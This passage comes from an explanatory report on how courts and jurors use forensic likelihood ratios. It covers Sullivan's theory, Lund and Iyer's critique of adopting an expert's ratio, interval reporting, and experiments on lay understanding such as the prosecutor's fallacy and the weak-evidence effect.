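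But the theorem only applies to people who follow the rules, and in the shoe and height example it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Lazic also suggests that prior odds of 1 to 1 may be appropriate in many cases. In the town example, those odds would greatly overstate the case against the defendant unless the fact-finder counted the 10,000 other possible sources as part of the evidence.

### Comparing likelihoods and nothing else

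The legal scholar Sean Sullivan goes further than the likelihoodists who want experts to report ratios without prior probabilities. Sullivan (2019), in *A Likelihood Story*, argues that verdicts themselves should rest on likelihoods. In his theory, the fact-finder takes the account most favourable to the claimant or prosecutor that best explains the evidence, and does the same for the other side. The fact-finder then divides the probability of the evidence under one account by its probability under the other. The claimant or prosecutor wins if the result is above a threshold, *k*:

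| Standard of proof | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | *k* = 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | *k* between 1 and 10 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | *k* of 10 or more |

Sullivan's best argument concerns prejudice. He imagines a judge who is 80% certain that the claim is true before hearing any evidence, because of past dealings with people from the defendant's country. The evidence then favours the defendant. If its likelihood ratio is 1/2 (this report's figure, not Sullivan's), the judge's odds that the claim is true fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so the claimant still wins. The judge would have applied Bayes' rule correctly and still decided the case on a prejudice. Under Sullivan's rule, the defendant would win.

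A forensic likelihood ratio fits Sullivan's theory more directly than it fits the others, because it already compares likelihoods. The fact-finder still has to allow for dependence between pieces of evidence, since the theory uses the probability of all the evidence together. The verdict does not depend on posterior odds, so the theory excludes formal use of Bayes' rule as a test of proof. Sullivan offers the theory as a guide to designing rules and procedure, and does not want to impose any formal model on jurors.

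However, the prior odds reflect more than prejudice. Suppose that whoever left the blood is certainly guilty, and that the blood is the only evidence. The ratio of 1,000 is far above the threshold of 10, but in the town of 10,001 people the probability that the defendant is guilty is 9%. Raising the threshold does not solve this, because in a village of 101 people the same ratio would give odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. The right threshold depends on how many people could have done it, and that number is part of what determines the prior odds.

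Sullivan also limits the comparison to facts that "could plausibly be true". Without some limit, a defendant could suggest an unknown identical twin and bring the ratio for any DNA match down to 1. But rejecting the twin as too far-fetched requires judging how probable he was before the DNA evidence. The theory is therefore more useful as a warning about where prior odds come from than as a rule for reaching verdicts.

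### What can a court do without a formula?

A court can weigh much of the evidence by ordinary reasoning. It can tell which side a finding supports, notice that a witness has ruled out an innocent explanation, and ask how many other people fit the evidence, as the English judges suggested in *Doheny*. It can also tell that two witnesses who talked to each other provide weaker evidence than two who did not. In such cases common experience shows how the evidence is connected, and a rough answer is often enough.

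Ordinary reasoning is much less reliable for judging how strong the combined evidence is. People may recognize that shoe size and height overlap without knowing whether the joint ratio is 17 or 40, and they may miss an overlap between two technical findings entirely. An expert should help when several findings come from the same kind of examination, when one laboratory result affects the meaning of another, or when the findings conflict.

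The expert can often account for the overlap between findings without presenting a combined total. In the burglary with the shoe mark, the expert could report that the shoe size has a likelihood ratio of 10, and that height adds a factor of only about 1.7 once shoe size is taken into account. The court can then weigh both findings with the alibi and the neighbour's evidence, without having to work out the overlap itself.

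## Should a court adopt the expert's ratio as its own?

In most of the examples so far, if the expert reported a ratio of 1,000, the judge or juror used 1,000, whether in a formula or in words. In 2017 Lund and Iyer, two statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), objected to this step. They argue that the ratio is the expert's own and that Bayes' rule does not require a fact-finder to adopt it.

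### Whose ratio is it?

Bayes' rule connects the probabilities of one person. For a juror it reads:

juror's posterior odds = juror's likelihood ratio × juror's prior odds.

Many descriptions of a trial change one term:

juror's posterior odds = **expert's** likelihood ratio × juror's prior odds.

Lund and Iyer call it a hybrid when a juror applies Bayes' rule with the expert's likelihood ratio instead of their own. A standard argument for Bayes' rule is that anyone who breaks it would accept a set of bets certain to lose money. This gives jurors a reason to keep their own beliefs consistent, but no reason to adopt the expert's number, since a juror can disagree with an expert without being inconsistent.

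Two people can also apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same data and still disagree. In their 2022 paper, Lund and Iyer imagine a machine that has tossed a coin eight times, giving five heads and then three tails. Someone who is sure the machine is fair gives a probability of 0.5 that the next toss will be heads. Someone who has no idea how biased it is, but thinks the tosses are independent, says 0.6. Someone who suspects that each toss depends on the one before says 0.325.

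Experts make similar choices when they calculate a likelihood ratio. If one expert reports a ratio of 89 for a glass fragment and another reports 20, the hybrid formula gives the juror two different posterior odds. The juror has to decide how much weight to give each report, and Lund and Iyer think the same applies when only one expert testifies.

### A glass example with many answers

Lund and Iyer recalculated a textbook example to show how much the expert's choices can change the likelihood ratio. Ten readings of refractive index from a broken window lie between 1.51840 and 1.51850, and five from a suspect's glass lie between 1.51844 and 1.51850. The textbook assumes that readings from one window follow a Normal distribution. For the population, it uses readings from 2,269 pieces of glass, which the analyst has to smooth into a curve. Three amounts of smoothing gave likelihood ratios of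 196, 184 and 72.

Lund and Iyer then looked for other curves that fit the data. They accepted any curve that passed a standard statistical test against the 2,269 readings and against 49 readings from a single pane. They arranged the possible assumptions from strict to loose, which they call a "lattice of assumptions", and worked out the range of ratios that each one allows. Stacked up, the ranges form an "uncertainty pyramid". A 2016 draft by Lund and Iyer gives the numbers:

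| Assumed shape of the curve for one window | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17 | 12,800 |
| Symmetrical with one peak | 0.3 | 16,600 |
| One peak | 0.06 | 279,000 |
| Any shape | about 1 in 130 billion | 164,000 |

Even the Normal row runs from "moderate support" to "very strong support" on ENFSI's verbal scale.

The two ends of that row, 17 and 12,800, are somewhat suspect. The 12,800 comes from a curve with so little smoothing that it has separate spikes at 1.5184 and 1.5185. On that curve, glass between those values, where most of the case readings lie, is almost nonexistent. An examiner would recognise this as an effect of rounding, since the population readings have only four decimal places. The 17 comes from a curve that jumps at exactly the average of the case readings, as if such glass were unusually common. Lund and Iyer concede that an analyst might find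 this curve unrealistic, but they kept it because a test is no longer fixed if the analyst drops odd-looking curves after setting it.

In another respect, the ranges are too narrow. "Any shape" includes every curve with one peak, so its highest ratio must be at least 279,000. Lund and Iyer got a lower figure because they tried only a small selection of curves, and they say the full ranges are probably wider.

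The example shows that more than one model can pass the same statistical test. It does not show that glass evidence is worthless, and its specific numbers are not meant to matter. More readings from more windows would narrow the choice of models, as would an examiner's knowledge of how glass varies.

Very large ratios are especially sensitive to assumptions. In another example, Lund and Iyer used software to score the similarity of simulated fingerprints. Among 100,000 pairs from different fingers, the highest score was 36. If a new pair scores 37, the data alone give an infinite ratio, and any finite figure depends on how the analyst extends the distribution of scores beyond the data.

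Lund and Iyer expect different reasonable models to agree fairly well for good DNA samples from one or a few people, and they accept that experts may be right to report likelihood ratios in those cases. In other cases, they want the expert to show the range of ratios and explain which models it covers. If that is impractical, they suggest treating the ratio as a score and interpreting it by how the method scores pairs of known origin.

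### Does anyone recommend the substitution?

NIST publicised Lund and Iyer's 2017 paper with a press release, and 11 days later someone raised its argument in an Australian case. Morrison (2017) responded to the press release by accusing Lund and Iyer of attacking a straw man by treating likelihood ratios as the expert's personal beliefs. He wrote that some supporters accept ratios based on untested judgement, but many insist on relevant data, measurements and statistical models.

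Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, also called the argument a straw man, but for a different reason. They agree that the hybrid formula is indefensible but say that nobody has recommended it. They describe a trial in which the expert explains the ratio and its basis, the lawyers cross-examine the expert, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the ratio. Jurors, they write, are "not obliged to use Bayes' theorem". They add that Lund and Iyer's objection, if valid, would apply to anything an expert tells a court.

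In their 2022 paper, Lund and Iyer responded with quotations. One group of forensic statisticians suggested telling the reader of a report that, whatever odds they start from, "my findings multiply those odds by one thousand". Colin Aitken and Anders Nordgaard described using the expert's ratio in the recipient's calculation as "an excellent method" of passing on information. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, from 2025, still writes the formula with the expert's ratio and the decision-maker's prior odds. So the hybrid is not a straw man, although few of its users would tell jurors to accept a ratio without question. Lund and Iyer compare the usual advice to telling people to have coffee, bringing them a cup, and expecting them to make their own.

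The expert knows about the findings, and the juror knows about the rest of the case. Aitken and Nordgaard defend the method by arguing that one person who knew everything would reach the same posterior odds as a juror who used the expert's ratio, provided the juror's other information is independent of the findings.

Lund and Iyer reply that this condition is too weak, because two unrelated facts can become connected once something else is known. If you toss two fair coins, you can't learn anything about one by looking at the other. But if you know that they landed the same way up, you can work out one from the other. For the argument to work, the juror's other information must make no difference to the probability of the findings *under either hypothesis*. Lund and Iyer also object that the expert's modelling choices are not facts, so a juror need not accept them.

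The expert's ratio is also the juror's if the juror accepts the expert's assumptions and nothing else in the case affects how probable the findings are under each hypothesis. Suppose an expert reports a ratio of 1,000 for a bloodstain that matches the defendant, assuming that any other source would be unrelated to the defendant. If a witness says the burglar looked like the defendant's brother, that ratio is too high for a juror who believes the witness, because a brother is more likely than an unrelated person to match.

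Another reply, from Aitken, Nordgaard and two colleagues, relies on a proof by I. J. Good. Suppose the evidence has probability *x* if the prosecution hypothesis is true and *y* if the defence hypothesis is true. An irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, has the same probability θ under either hypothesis. Adding it to the evidence changes the two probabilities to θ*x* and θ*y*. An irrelevant fact should not change the strength of the evidence, so any measure of strength that depends only on *x* and *y* must depend only on *x*/*y*, the likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer accept the proof. But Good assumed a single judge, and said he did so to avoid the complication of several people with different probabilities. His proof supports using the ratio to express anyone's own assessment of the evidence, but it doesn't show that one person should adopt another's ratio.

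### What remains in dispute

Gittelson, Morrison, and Lund and Iyer all accept that fact-finders may give the evidence a different weight from the expert's, and that the expert should explain the assumptions. They disagree about what the expert should present.

Gittelson and colleagues think every scientific assessment of the strength of evidence should include a likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer see the ratio as one possible tool. They think an expert who picks one model from the many that fit the data goes beyond their expertise, much like an expert who picks the prior odds.

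Morrison thinks a court should ask whether the expert's system has performed well enough in tests under conditions like those of the case. It need not consider whether another model would have given a different answer. If the system's performance is fair but not good, he says, the jury might use a more conservative value than the one the expert reported.

Morrison's question is easier for a court to deal with. A range of models has no natural limit, and Gittelson and colleagues point out that varying the model often captures only a small part of the possible variation, because judgements about the hypotheses and other matters come before the choice of model. Tests with known answers can show whether a method's ratios are about the right size, whichever model produced them. Where nobody has done relevant tests, though, Lund and Iyer's range is at least a warning.

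### One number or an interval?

Experts also disagree about whether to report a likelihood ratio with an interval around it, as scientists often do with measurements. Suppose the laboratory tests 2,000 people in the town to estimate how common the blood feature is, and finds it in two of them.

Morrison and his colleague Ewald Enzinger argue that once the expert has fixed the hypotheses and the population, the ratio has a true but unknown value. Testing everyone in the town would show how common the feature is, and a sample of 2,000 gives an estimate. Two people in the sample have the feature, so its estimated frequency is 1 in 1,000 and the estimated ratio is 1,000. A standard 95% interval for the frequency runs from about 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 280, which gives an interval of about 280 to 8,300 for the ratio.

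Charles Berger and Klaas Slooten, in their article "The LR does not exist", take the opposite view, as do Biedermann, Bozza, Taroni and others. They hold that a probability describes what a person knows, so there is no true ratio to estimate. Gittelson and colleagues agree, and add that it is the hypotheses that are true or false. On this view, an expert who does not know how common the feature is should average over the possible frequencies, weighting each according to the data. The result already includes the expert's uncertainty, so it needs no interval.

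In the bloodstain example, if the blood came from someone else in the town, that person also has the feature, which makes three people out of 2,001. If the expert starts by treating every frequency as equally probable, she finds the average frequency by adding one to the count and two to the total. The probability that the defendant shares the feature by chance is then 4/2,003, and the ratio is about 500. It is lower than 1,000 because the average allows for the possibility that the feature is more common than the sample suggests.

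Here is what a court might hear from each expert, with a small sample and a large one:

| Feature found in | Expert who estimates a true value | Expert who states a personal probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2,000 people | "about 1,000 times more probable, with a 95% interval from 280 to 8,300" | "about 500 times more probable" |
| 20 of 20,000 people | "about 1,000 times more probable, with a 95% interval from 650 to 1,600" | "about 900 times more probable" |

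A juror who wants to multiply the prior odds by the ratio needs a single figure, since an interval leaves open which number to use. Other jurors may learn more from the interval, because a single figure doesn't show how much data it is based on. An expert who found the feature in 400 of 200,000 people would also report a ratio of about 500, but a few more tests would hardly change that result, while they could easily change one based on finding the feature in two people. An expert who gives a single figure can solve this by also telling the court the sample size.

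An interval may lead the court to take 280 as the worst case, but it accounts only for sampling variation, not for a badly chosen population or a mix-up at the laboratory. Morrison has suggested that both sides might accept models that give more cautious ratios when the results would otherwise vary too much. The figure of 500 is an example, and it would be further below 1,000 with fewer data.

The idea of a true value works best when there is something to count. It is harder to say what the true probability is of finding two glass fragments on the coat of a man who kicked in this particular window. Experts often answer such questions by judgement. The evidence scholar Michael Risinger has doubts about likelihood ratios that rest on subjective probabilities. A ratio of two personal estimates is itself a personal estimate, however precise it looks. The errors can be large, as with the handwriting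 examiners who misjudged the frequency of features by 21 percentage points on average.

A court once asked for the "error margin" of a signature analysis. One group of forensic scientists proposed an answer based on the examiner's judgement. Morrison, Ballentyne and Geoghegan (2018), in *A response to Marquis et al (2017)*, interpreted the question as a request to test the method and report the results.

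### Giving the court the test results

Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, propose that courts hear such results routinely, so that fact-finders can weigh the expert's opinion for themselves. Their starting point is that the expert's statement is itself a piece of evidence. A juror can ask how often this expert would say this if the prosecution hypothesis were true, and how often if the defence hypothesis were true:

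juror's ratio = P(expert says this | Hp) / P(expert says this | Hd).

In an example from their 2022 paper, an expert declares that two items share a source. At first the juror assumes only that the expert says this more often when it is true than when it is false. Averaging over all the possibilities, the juror gets probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, a ratio of just 2. Then the juror learns that in tests the expert declared a common source for 95% of the pairs that had one and 5% of the pairs that did not. The more tests there were, the closer the juror's ratio gets to 95/5 = 19:

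| Tests of each kind | Juror's ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 18.6 |

This approach also works when the expert reports a likelihood ratio. A juror who knows how the badly calibrated method described earlier performed in tests should treat a ratio of 100 from it as a ratio of 9.

Lund and Iyer object to saying only that a method "has been validated", because that leaves out how many tests there were, under what conditions, and with what results. The same expert opinion deserves more weight when it follows many tests without an error than when it follows a few tests with several errors.

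Under this proposal, someone still has to decide whether the tests resemble the case, since an expert who does well with clear fingerprints may do badly with smudged ones. A juror who relied only on test results could never give the evidence a ratio much larger than the number of tests. After 1,000 error-free tests of each kind, a match would get a ratio of about 1,000, even for a DNA profile that one person in a billion has. That is a reasonable allowance for laboratory mistakes, but it ignores what genetics adds if a second laboratory repeats the test and rules out a mix-up. Lund and Iyer expect, but have not shown, that most people can understand test results.

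### Testimony or a multiplier

Lund and Iyer's objection counts more heavily against requiring jurors to do arithmetic than against likelihood ratios, though it is sometimes read as a case against the ratios themselves. Only the hybrid formula would have a juror multiply their prior odds by the expert's ratio, and Bayes' rule does not support that formula unless the juror has independently arrived at the same ratio. Lund and Iyer do not require a more complicated calculation in its place. They doubt that a real juror would carry out the analysis in their examples, and they allow people to go straight to their final odds.

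Gittelson and colleagues also conclude that the expert's ratio is testimony if the jury may accept, reject or modify it. Jurors already treat other expert opinions this way. Morrison notes that even when an expert claims to be 100% certain, the jury may be less sure.

*Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014), which sets out a "Leiden consensus", also distinguishes accepting likelihood ratios from adopting Bayes' rule. But it warns that the ratios rest on many assumptions, some of them "extremely soft". Cross-examination should test the soft ones.

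A fact-finder who discounts the ratio, like the judge in the earlier example who treated 1,000 as 3, has to give a reason. A judge might write that the match was good evidence but weaker than the reported ratio, because the laboratory had tested its method only on fresh blood and this stain was weeks old. An appeal court could examine that reasoning even though the judge stated no odds and did no multiplication.

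## Do lay people understand likelihood ratios?

Jurors who hear a likelihood ratio need to understand it, even though they do not have to multiply their prior odds by it. Psychologists usually test this understanding by giving volunteers a short account of a crime, adding an expert's evidence and asking how probable it is that the suspect is guilty. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which volunteers saw numerical likelihood ratios, and concluded that the research does not yet show which way of presenting a ratio people understand best.

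Many of the results rely on the effective likelihood ratio, a person's posterior odds divided by their prior odds. The judge in the earlier example, who accepted a ratio of 1,000 but moved the odds only from 1:10 to 3:10, had an effective ratio of 3.

The reviewers compared the papers on three tests:

| Test | What a person has to do to pass | Papers that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Give a stronger ratio more weight than a weaker one | 11 |
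| Agreement with Bayes' rule ("orthodoxy") | Have an effective ratio close to the one the expert reported | 9 |
| Avoiding fallacies ("coherence") | Avoid mistakes such as the prosecutor's fallacy | 9 |

### Does a larger ratio carry more weight?

In most of the 11 papers, people gave more weight to stronger evidence, whether the expert stated a likelihood ratio, a random-match probability or a phrase such as "strong support". But nearly all these experiments compared only two strengths, often about 100 and a million. The few that used more values suggest that people can tell large ratios from small ones but notice few finer differences.

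Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, tested students and online volunteers with shoeprint evidence. Participants gave more weight to a ratio of 450 than to 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. In 2023 Ribeiro and others tested five ratios. Volunteers' average answers were about the same for 5 and 55, and higher but again about the same for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest that responses jump at a threshold between 100 and 450 and are flat on either side.

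They offer this as a hypothesis, and some results from ratios on both sides of the supposed threshold do not fit it. A 1996 experiment found no difference between ratios of 100 and 1,000. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes a study by Garrett and others in which varying the fingerprint ratio from 10 to 100,000 did not significantly change how probable jurors thought it was that the suspect was the source.

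People judge the strength of evidence better when they can compare two statements directly. In a 2018 experiment, only 18% of those who compared two random-match probabilities wrongly thought 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million. Jurors usually hear one number, with nothing to compare it with.

### How much weight do people give it?

Lay people give a likelihood ratio much less weight than Bayes' rule would. When the expert reported a ratio of a million, the median effective ratio was often below 10. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 and accepts a ratio of a million should end at 100 to 1, but with an effective ratio of 10 they end at 1 to 1,000. The shortfall was the same when the expert gave a random-match probability or described the strength of the evidence in words. The one possible exception among the nine papers was a pilot study, but its answer scales were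 so inconsistent that Morrison and colleagues could not see how its effective ratios were calculated.

Part of the shortfall comes from how researchers ask for answers. A person who answers in whole percentages from 1 to 99 can move at most from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 99 to 1, an effective likelihood ratio of 9,801. Someone who accepted a likelihood ratio of a million could not show it on this scale.

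Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested the effect of the scale used to report a match. They gave 541 American volunteers the case of a woman assaulted in her home. Police suspected a man seen nearby, but he did not fit her description and had an alibi. The volunteers first learned that tests on DNA from a tap, or on a shoeprint from the bathroom floor, were inconclusive, and only 3.6% would have convicted. They were then asked to suppose that the suspect had matched. The expert gave the strength of the match as a likelihood ratio of 100 or a million, as the equivalent random-match probability, or in words.

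About half the volunteers wrote down their own odds, and their median effective ratio was 1.5. The others ticked one of 17 steps that ran from "impossible" to "certain", most of them a factor of ten apart. They moved up about two steps for DNA, a ratio of 100, and one step for a shoeprint, a ratio of 10.

Thompson and Newman suspect that the odds people write down understate their beliefs, because most people wrote numbers of only one or two digits. Morrison and colleagues suspect that the list of steps overstates them, because people may pick a place on it without regard to the printed numbers. Nobody has settled which is right. With both methods, however, DNA carried more weight than a shoeprint when the expert gave identical figures for them. The final conviction rates were 24% for DNA and 10% for shoeprints.

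### Do charts and explanations help?

Finkelstein and Fairley wanted to give jurors a table so they would not have to do the multiplication themselves. Dale Nance and Scott Morris tested a similar aid in 2002 on former jurors and members of a jury pool. They used a likelihood ratio of 25 and gave some participants a chart that paired prior probabilities with posterior ones. A juror with a prior of 20% could read off a posterior of 86%.

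The median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9.0 without the chart and between 4.1 and 5.4 with it. At an effective ratio of 5, the juror who started at 20% would end at 56%. Nance and Morris later repeated the test in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, a large study of an Illinois jury pool, using a much larger ratio (Morrison and colleagues give it as 4,000 in one place and 40,000 in another). The median effective ratio was 7.0 with or without the chart, and the paper concludes that jurors tend to undervalue forensic matches.

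These jurors were shown the result of the calculation and did not adopt it. That counts against Finkelstein and Fairley's procedure, but it does not prove that the jurors misunderstood the ratio, because they may have read the chart correctly and not believed the laboratory.

Most experiments have used written testimony and given no explanation of what a likelihood ratio means. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people a video of an expert testifying about a voice recording. The expert reported a ratio of 30 or 3,000, and for some viewers also explained what the ratio means and how to apply Bayes' rule. The researchers varied the other evidence to raise or lower the prior odds. Each person gave their odds before and after the testimony.

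Viewers gave 3,000 more weight than 30, but most had an effective ratio below the reported one. Many also started at even odds, which made their answers ambiguous. If someone moves from even odds to 30 to 1 after hearing a ratio of 30, they may have applied Bayes' rule, or they may have committed the prosecutor's fallacy and taken the ratio for the posterior odds. Leaving out the people whose answers fitted both descriptions gives these results:

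| | Heard the explanation (232 people) | Did not hear it (272 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed Bayes' rule | 7 (3%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) |
| Did neither | 194 (84%) | 223 (82%) |

Thompson and colleagues did not consider this convincing evidence that the explanation helped. A better explanation might work better. The expert's first worked example started from prior odds of 1, which may have encouraged the fallacy, and it used a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of the ratio in the case. Morrison and colleagues recommend testing an explanation that uses the actual ratio and prior odds other than 1.

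### When weak support backfires

A likelihood ratio of 5 supports the prosecution, though only weakly. Martire and colleagues found that people who heard that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution's hypothesis tended to think the suspect *less* likely to be guilty afterwards. They named this the weak-evidence effect. It did not appear when the weak support was for the defence.

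A follow-up in 2014 measured how many people made this mistake with each format. The ratio was 5.5:

| What people saw | Share who treated it as evidence for the other side |
|---|---|
| A phrase ("weak or limited" support) | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| The phrase, with the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| The number | 13% |

Perhaps people expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence, and hear "weak" as an admission that the test failed. People can make this mistake without doing any arithmetic, so it could mislead a jury that weighs everything in words. Some of the 13% may not have been paying attention. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, where nobody called the evidence weak, 6% to 8% of volunteers also moved in the wrong direction.

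These results support giving the number whenever the expert has one, and printing the whole scale beside any phrase. They are less informative about the phrases that the Forensic Science Regulator wants from experts who rely on experience. Those phrases describe how much more probable the *findings* are under one hypothesis than under another. None of the 17 papers tested that wording, since all the phrases in the experiments described support for a hypothesis.

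### How common is the prosecutor's fallacy?

Estimates of how often people commit the fallacy run from 2% to 93%, depending mostly on how researchers test for it. Some check whether people's own answers equal the figure the fallacy would produce. Others show people a fallacious statement and ask whether it is correct, as Taroni and Aitken did in 1998 with excerpts from real trials, and Bali and others did in 2021.

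| Study | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nance and Morris (2002) | People's own answers | 8% with a ratio, 2% with a random-match probability |
| Thompson and colleagues (2025) | People's own answers | 13% to 17% with a ratio |
| Thompson and Newman | Fallacious statements | 86% with a ratio, 78% with a random-match probability, 26% with a phrase |
| Bali and others (2021) | Fallacious statement | 93% with a ratio, 74% with a random-match probability, 84% with a phrase |
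| Taroni and Aitken (1998) | Fallacious statements from trials | 69% of forensic-medicine students, 32% of forensic-science students, 15% of criminal-justice professionals |

Morrison and colleagues think the questions may have produced some of the high error rates. People may accept a statement because it sounds like what the expert said. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, 75% of those who had heard a random-match probability accepted a fallacious statement worded as "one chance in" some number, compared with 62% of those who had heard a likelihood ratio.

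More than a quarter of their volunteers also accepted both the prosecutor's version of the mistake and its opposite, that the match has little value because many other people could have left the trace. These views are hard to hold at once, yet the volunteers had rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. Their answers were still related to their verdicts. Of those who accepted only the prosecutor's version, 32% voted to convict, compared with 3% of those who accepted only its opposite and 15% of those who accepted neither.

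In two Dutch experiments, van Straalen and others counted people as committing the fallacy if they agreed that there was "more than a 50% chance" that a fingermark was the suspect's. About 40% agreed when the likelihood ratio was 5 million. Morrison and colleagues object that these people may have combined the ratio with their own view of the case. With a ratio of 5 million, anyone whose prior odds were better than 1 to 5 million could correctly agree with the statement.

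The low rates are also uncertain, because Nance and Morris counted only people who answered 96%, the figure the fallacy gives for a likelihood ratio of 25. They would have missed a juror who reasoned the same way but rounded to 95%. Even at a rate of 13%, an average jury of twelve would include one or two people who commit the fallacy.

### Is agreement with Bayes' rule the right test?

Jurors need not apply Bayes' rule, but if they accept a likelihood ratio and state their odds before and after hearing it, the later odds should equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio. Agreement with the rule is therefore a fair test of understanding if people accept the expert's ratio and apply it to the question the expert addressed. Few of the experiments ensured that either condition held.

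In six of the nine papers that used this test, the likelihood ratio concerned the source of a trace, but the researchers asked volunteers about guilt. A volunteer who thought the suspect might have left a shoeprint on an innocent visit would rightly change their estimate of the suspect's guilt less than their estimate of whether the suspect left the print.

People may also have good reasons to discount the ratio. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, the expert admitted under cross-examination that the figure covered only coincidence, and not laboratory error or planted evidence. The volunteers estimated the probability of each. If *M* is the probability of a coincidental match, *L* of a false report by the laboratory and *F* of a frame-up, the ratio they should have used is

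1 / [F + M(1 − F) + L(1 − M)(1 − F)].

Someone who thinks laboratory error and a frame-up each have a 1 in 1,000 chance should treat a reported likelihood ratio of a million as about 500. That person would fail a test where the correct answer is a million, despite having understood the evidence.

The volunteers who ticked a step gave DNA about the weight that their own estimates implied, but they gave shoeprints only about a thirtieth of the implied weight. Those who wrote down odds gave the evidence far too little weight overall. Their estimates implied a median ratio of 98, but their median effective ratio was 1.5. Doubts about error can therefore explain the drop from a million to about 100, but not the further drop to 1.5. Thompson and Newman suggest that people find some kinds of evidence less credible for reasons beyond the risk of error, but they did not measure credibility, so they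 could not test this.

Jurors do not always give evidence too little weight. In a study by Thompson et al., *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, members of a county jury pool considered a DNA match with a random-match probability of 1 in a trillion. According to Thompson and Newman's summary, these jurors mostly gave the match the right weight, but gave it too much when the risk of laboratory error was high.

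Distrust of the laboratory would also produce one half of the pattern that Ribeiro and others found. This is how much weight a consistent juror would give each of their ratios, leaving aside frame-ups:

| Reported ratio | If the laboratory falsely reports a match 1 time in 10 | If it does so 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 55 | 8.6 | 52 |
| 550 | 9.8 | 355 |
| 5,500 | 10 | 846 |
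| 550,000 | 10 | 998 |

A very distrustful juror should treat likelihood ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 almost alike, as the volunteers did. A percentage scale would also hide the difference, since even 550 takes a person from even odds to 99.8%. But the same juror should give 55 more than twice the weight of 5, and only slightly less weight than 550. Distrust could therefore explain why the volunteers treated the three largest ratios almost alike, but not why they treated 5 and 55 alike and gave 550 more weight.

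In the 2025 experiment, people who rated the testimony more highly had higher effective ratios, as discounting would produce. People with higher prior odds had lower effective ratios, perhaps because they were reluctant to reach extreme odds. Neither result shows how any one person reasoned. A juror with an effective ratio of 7 for a reported ratio of 25 might think the laboratory wrongly reports a match about one time in nine, might have been thinking about guilt, or might not have known what 25 meant and raised their odds a little.

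Morrison and colleagues propose asking people both for the posterior odds they actually hold and for the odds that would follow from applying Bayes' rule to the reported ratio. Someone who gets the second right but gives a lower figure for the first is discounting the evidence. Someone who gets the second wrong may still understand enough for a court that does not calculate posterior odds, provided they know which side the finding favours, can tell strong evidence from weak, and do not mistake the ratio for the odds of guilt. People who show the weak-evidence effect or commit the prosecutor's fallacy do not meet that standard.

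Poor results for likelihood ratios also favour another format only if that format does better. Kennedy and Champod report that when Bali and Martire gave people a whole expert report instead of a short extract, it made no significant difference whether the conclusion was a ratio, a random-match probability, a phrase or a categorical statement. Ribeiro and others got better-calibrated judgements by telling people how often examiners make mistakes, which gives some support to Lund and Iyer's proposal to give jurors test results. Morrison and colleagues object that error rates describe yes-or-no decisions, so they cannot measure the performance of a method that reports ratios.

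Professional judges may do better than volunteers. *Likelihood ratios in psychological expert opinion, and their reception by professional judges* (2022) describes studies of Dutch judges who read psychologists' reports. In one study, 39 judges valued a report with likelihood ratios about as highly as a conventional one. In another, 79 judges rated their own understanding and took a test, and the researchers considered their understanding satisfactory.

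Juries might also do better than their members would alone, since one juror who understands the ratio can correct the others, or worse if a confident juror misleads them. Hans's *Juries Judging Science* considers both the contribution of group deliberation and the abilities of individual jurors. All 17 papers in the review collected answers from people individually.
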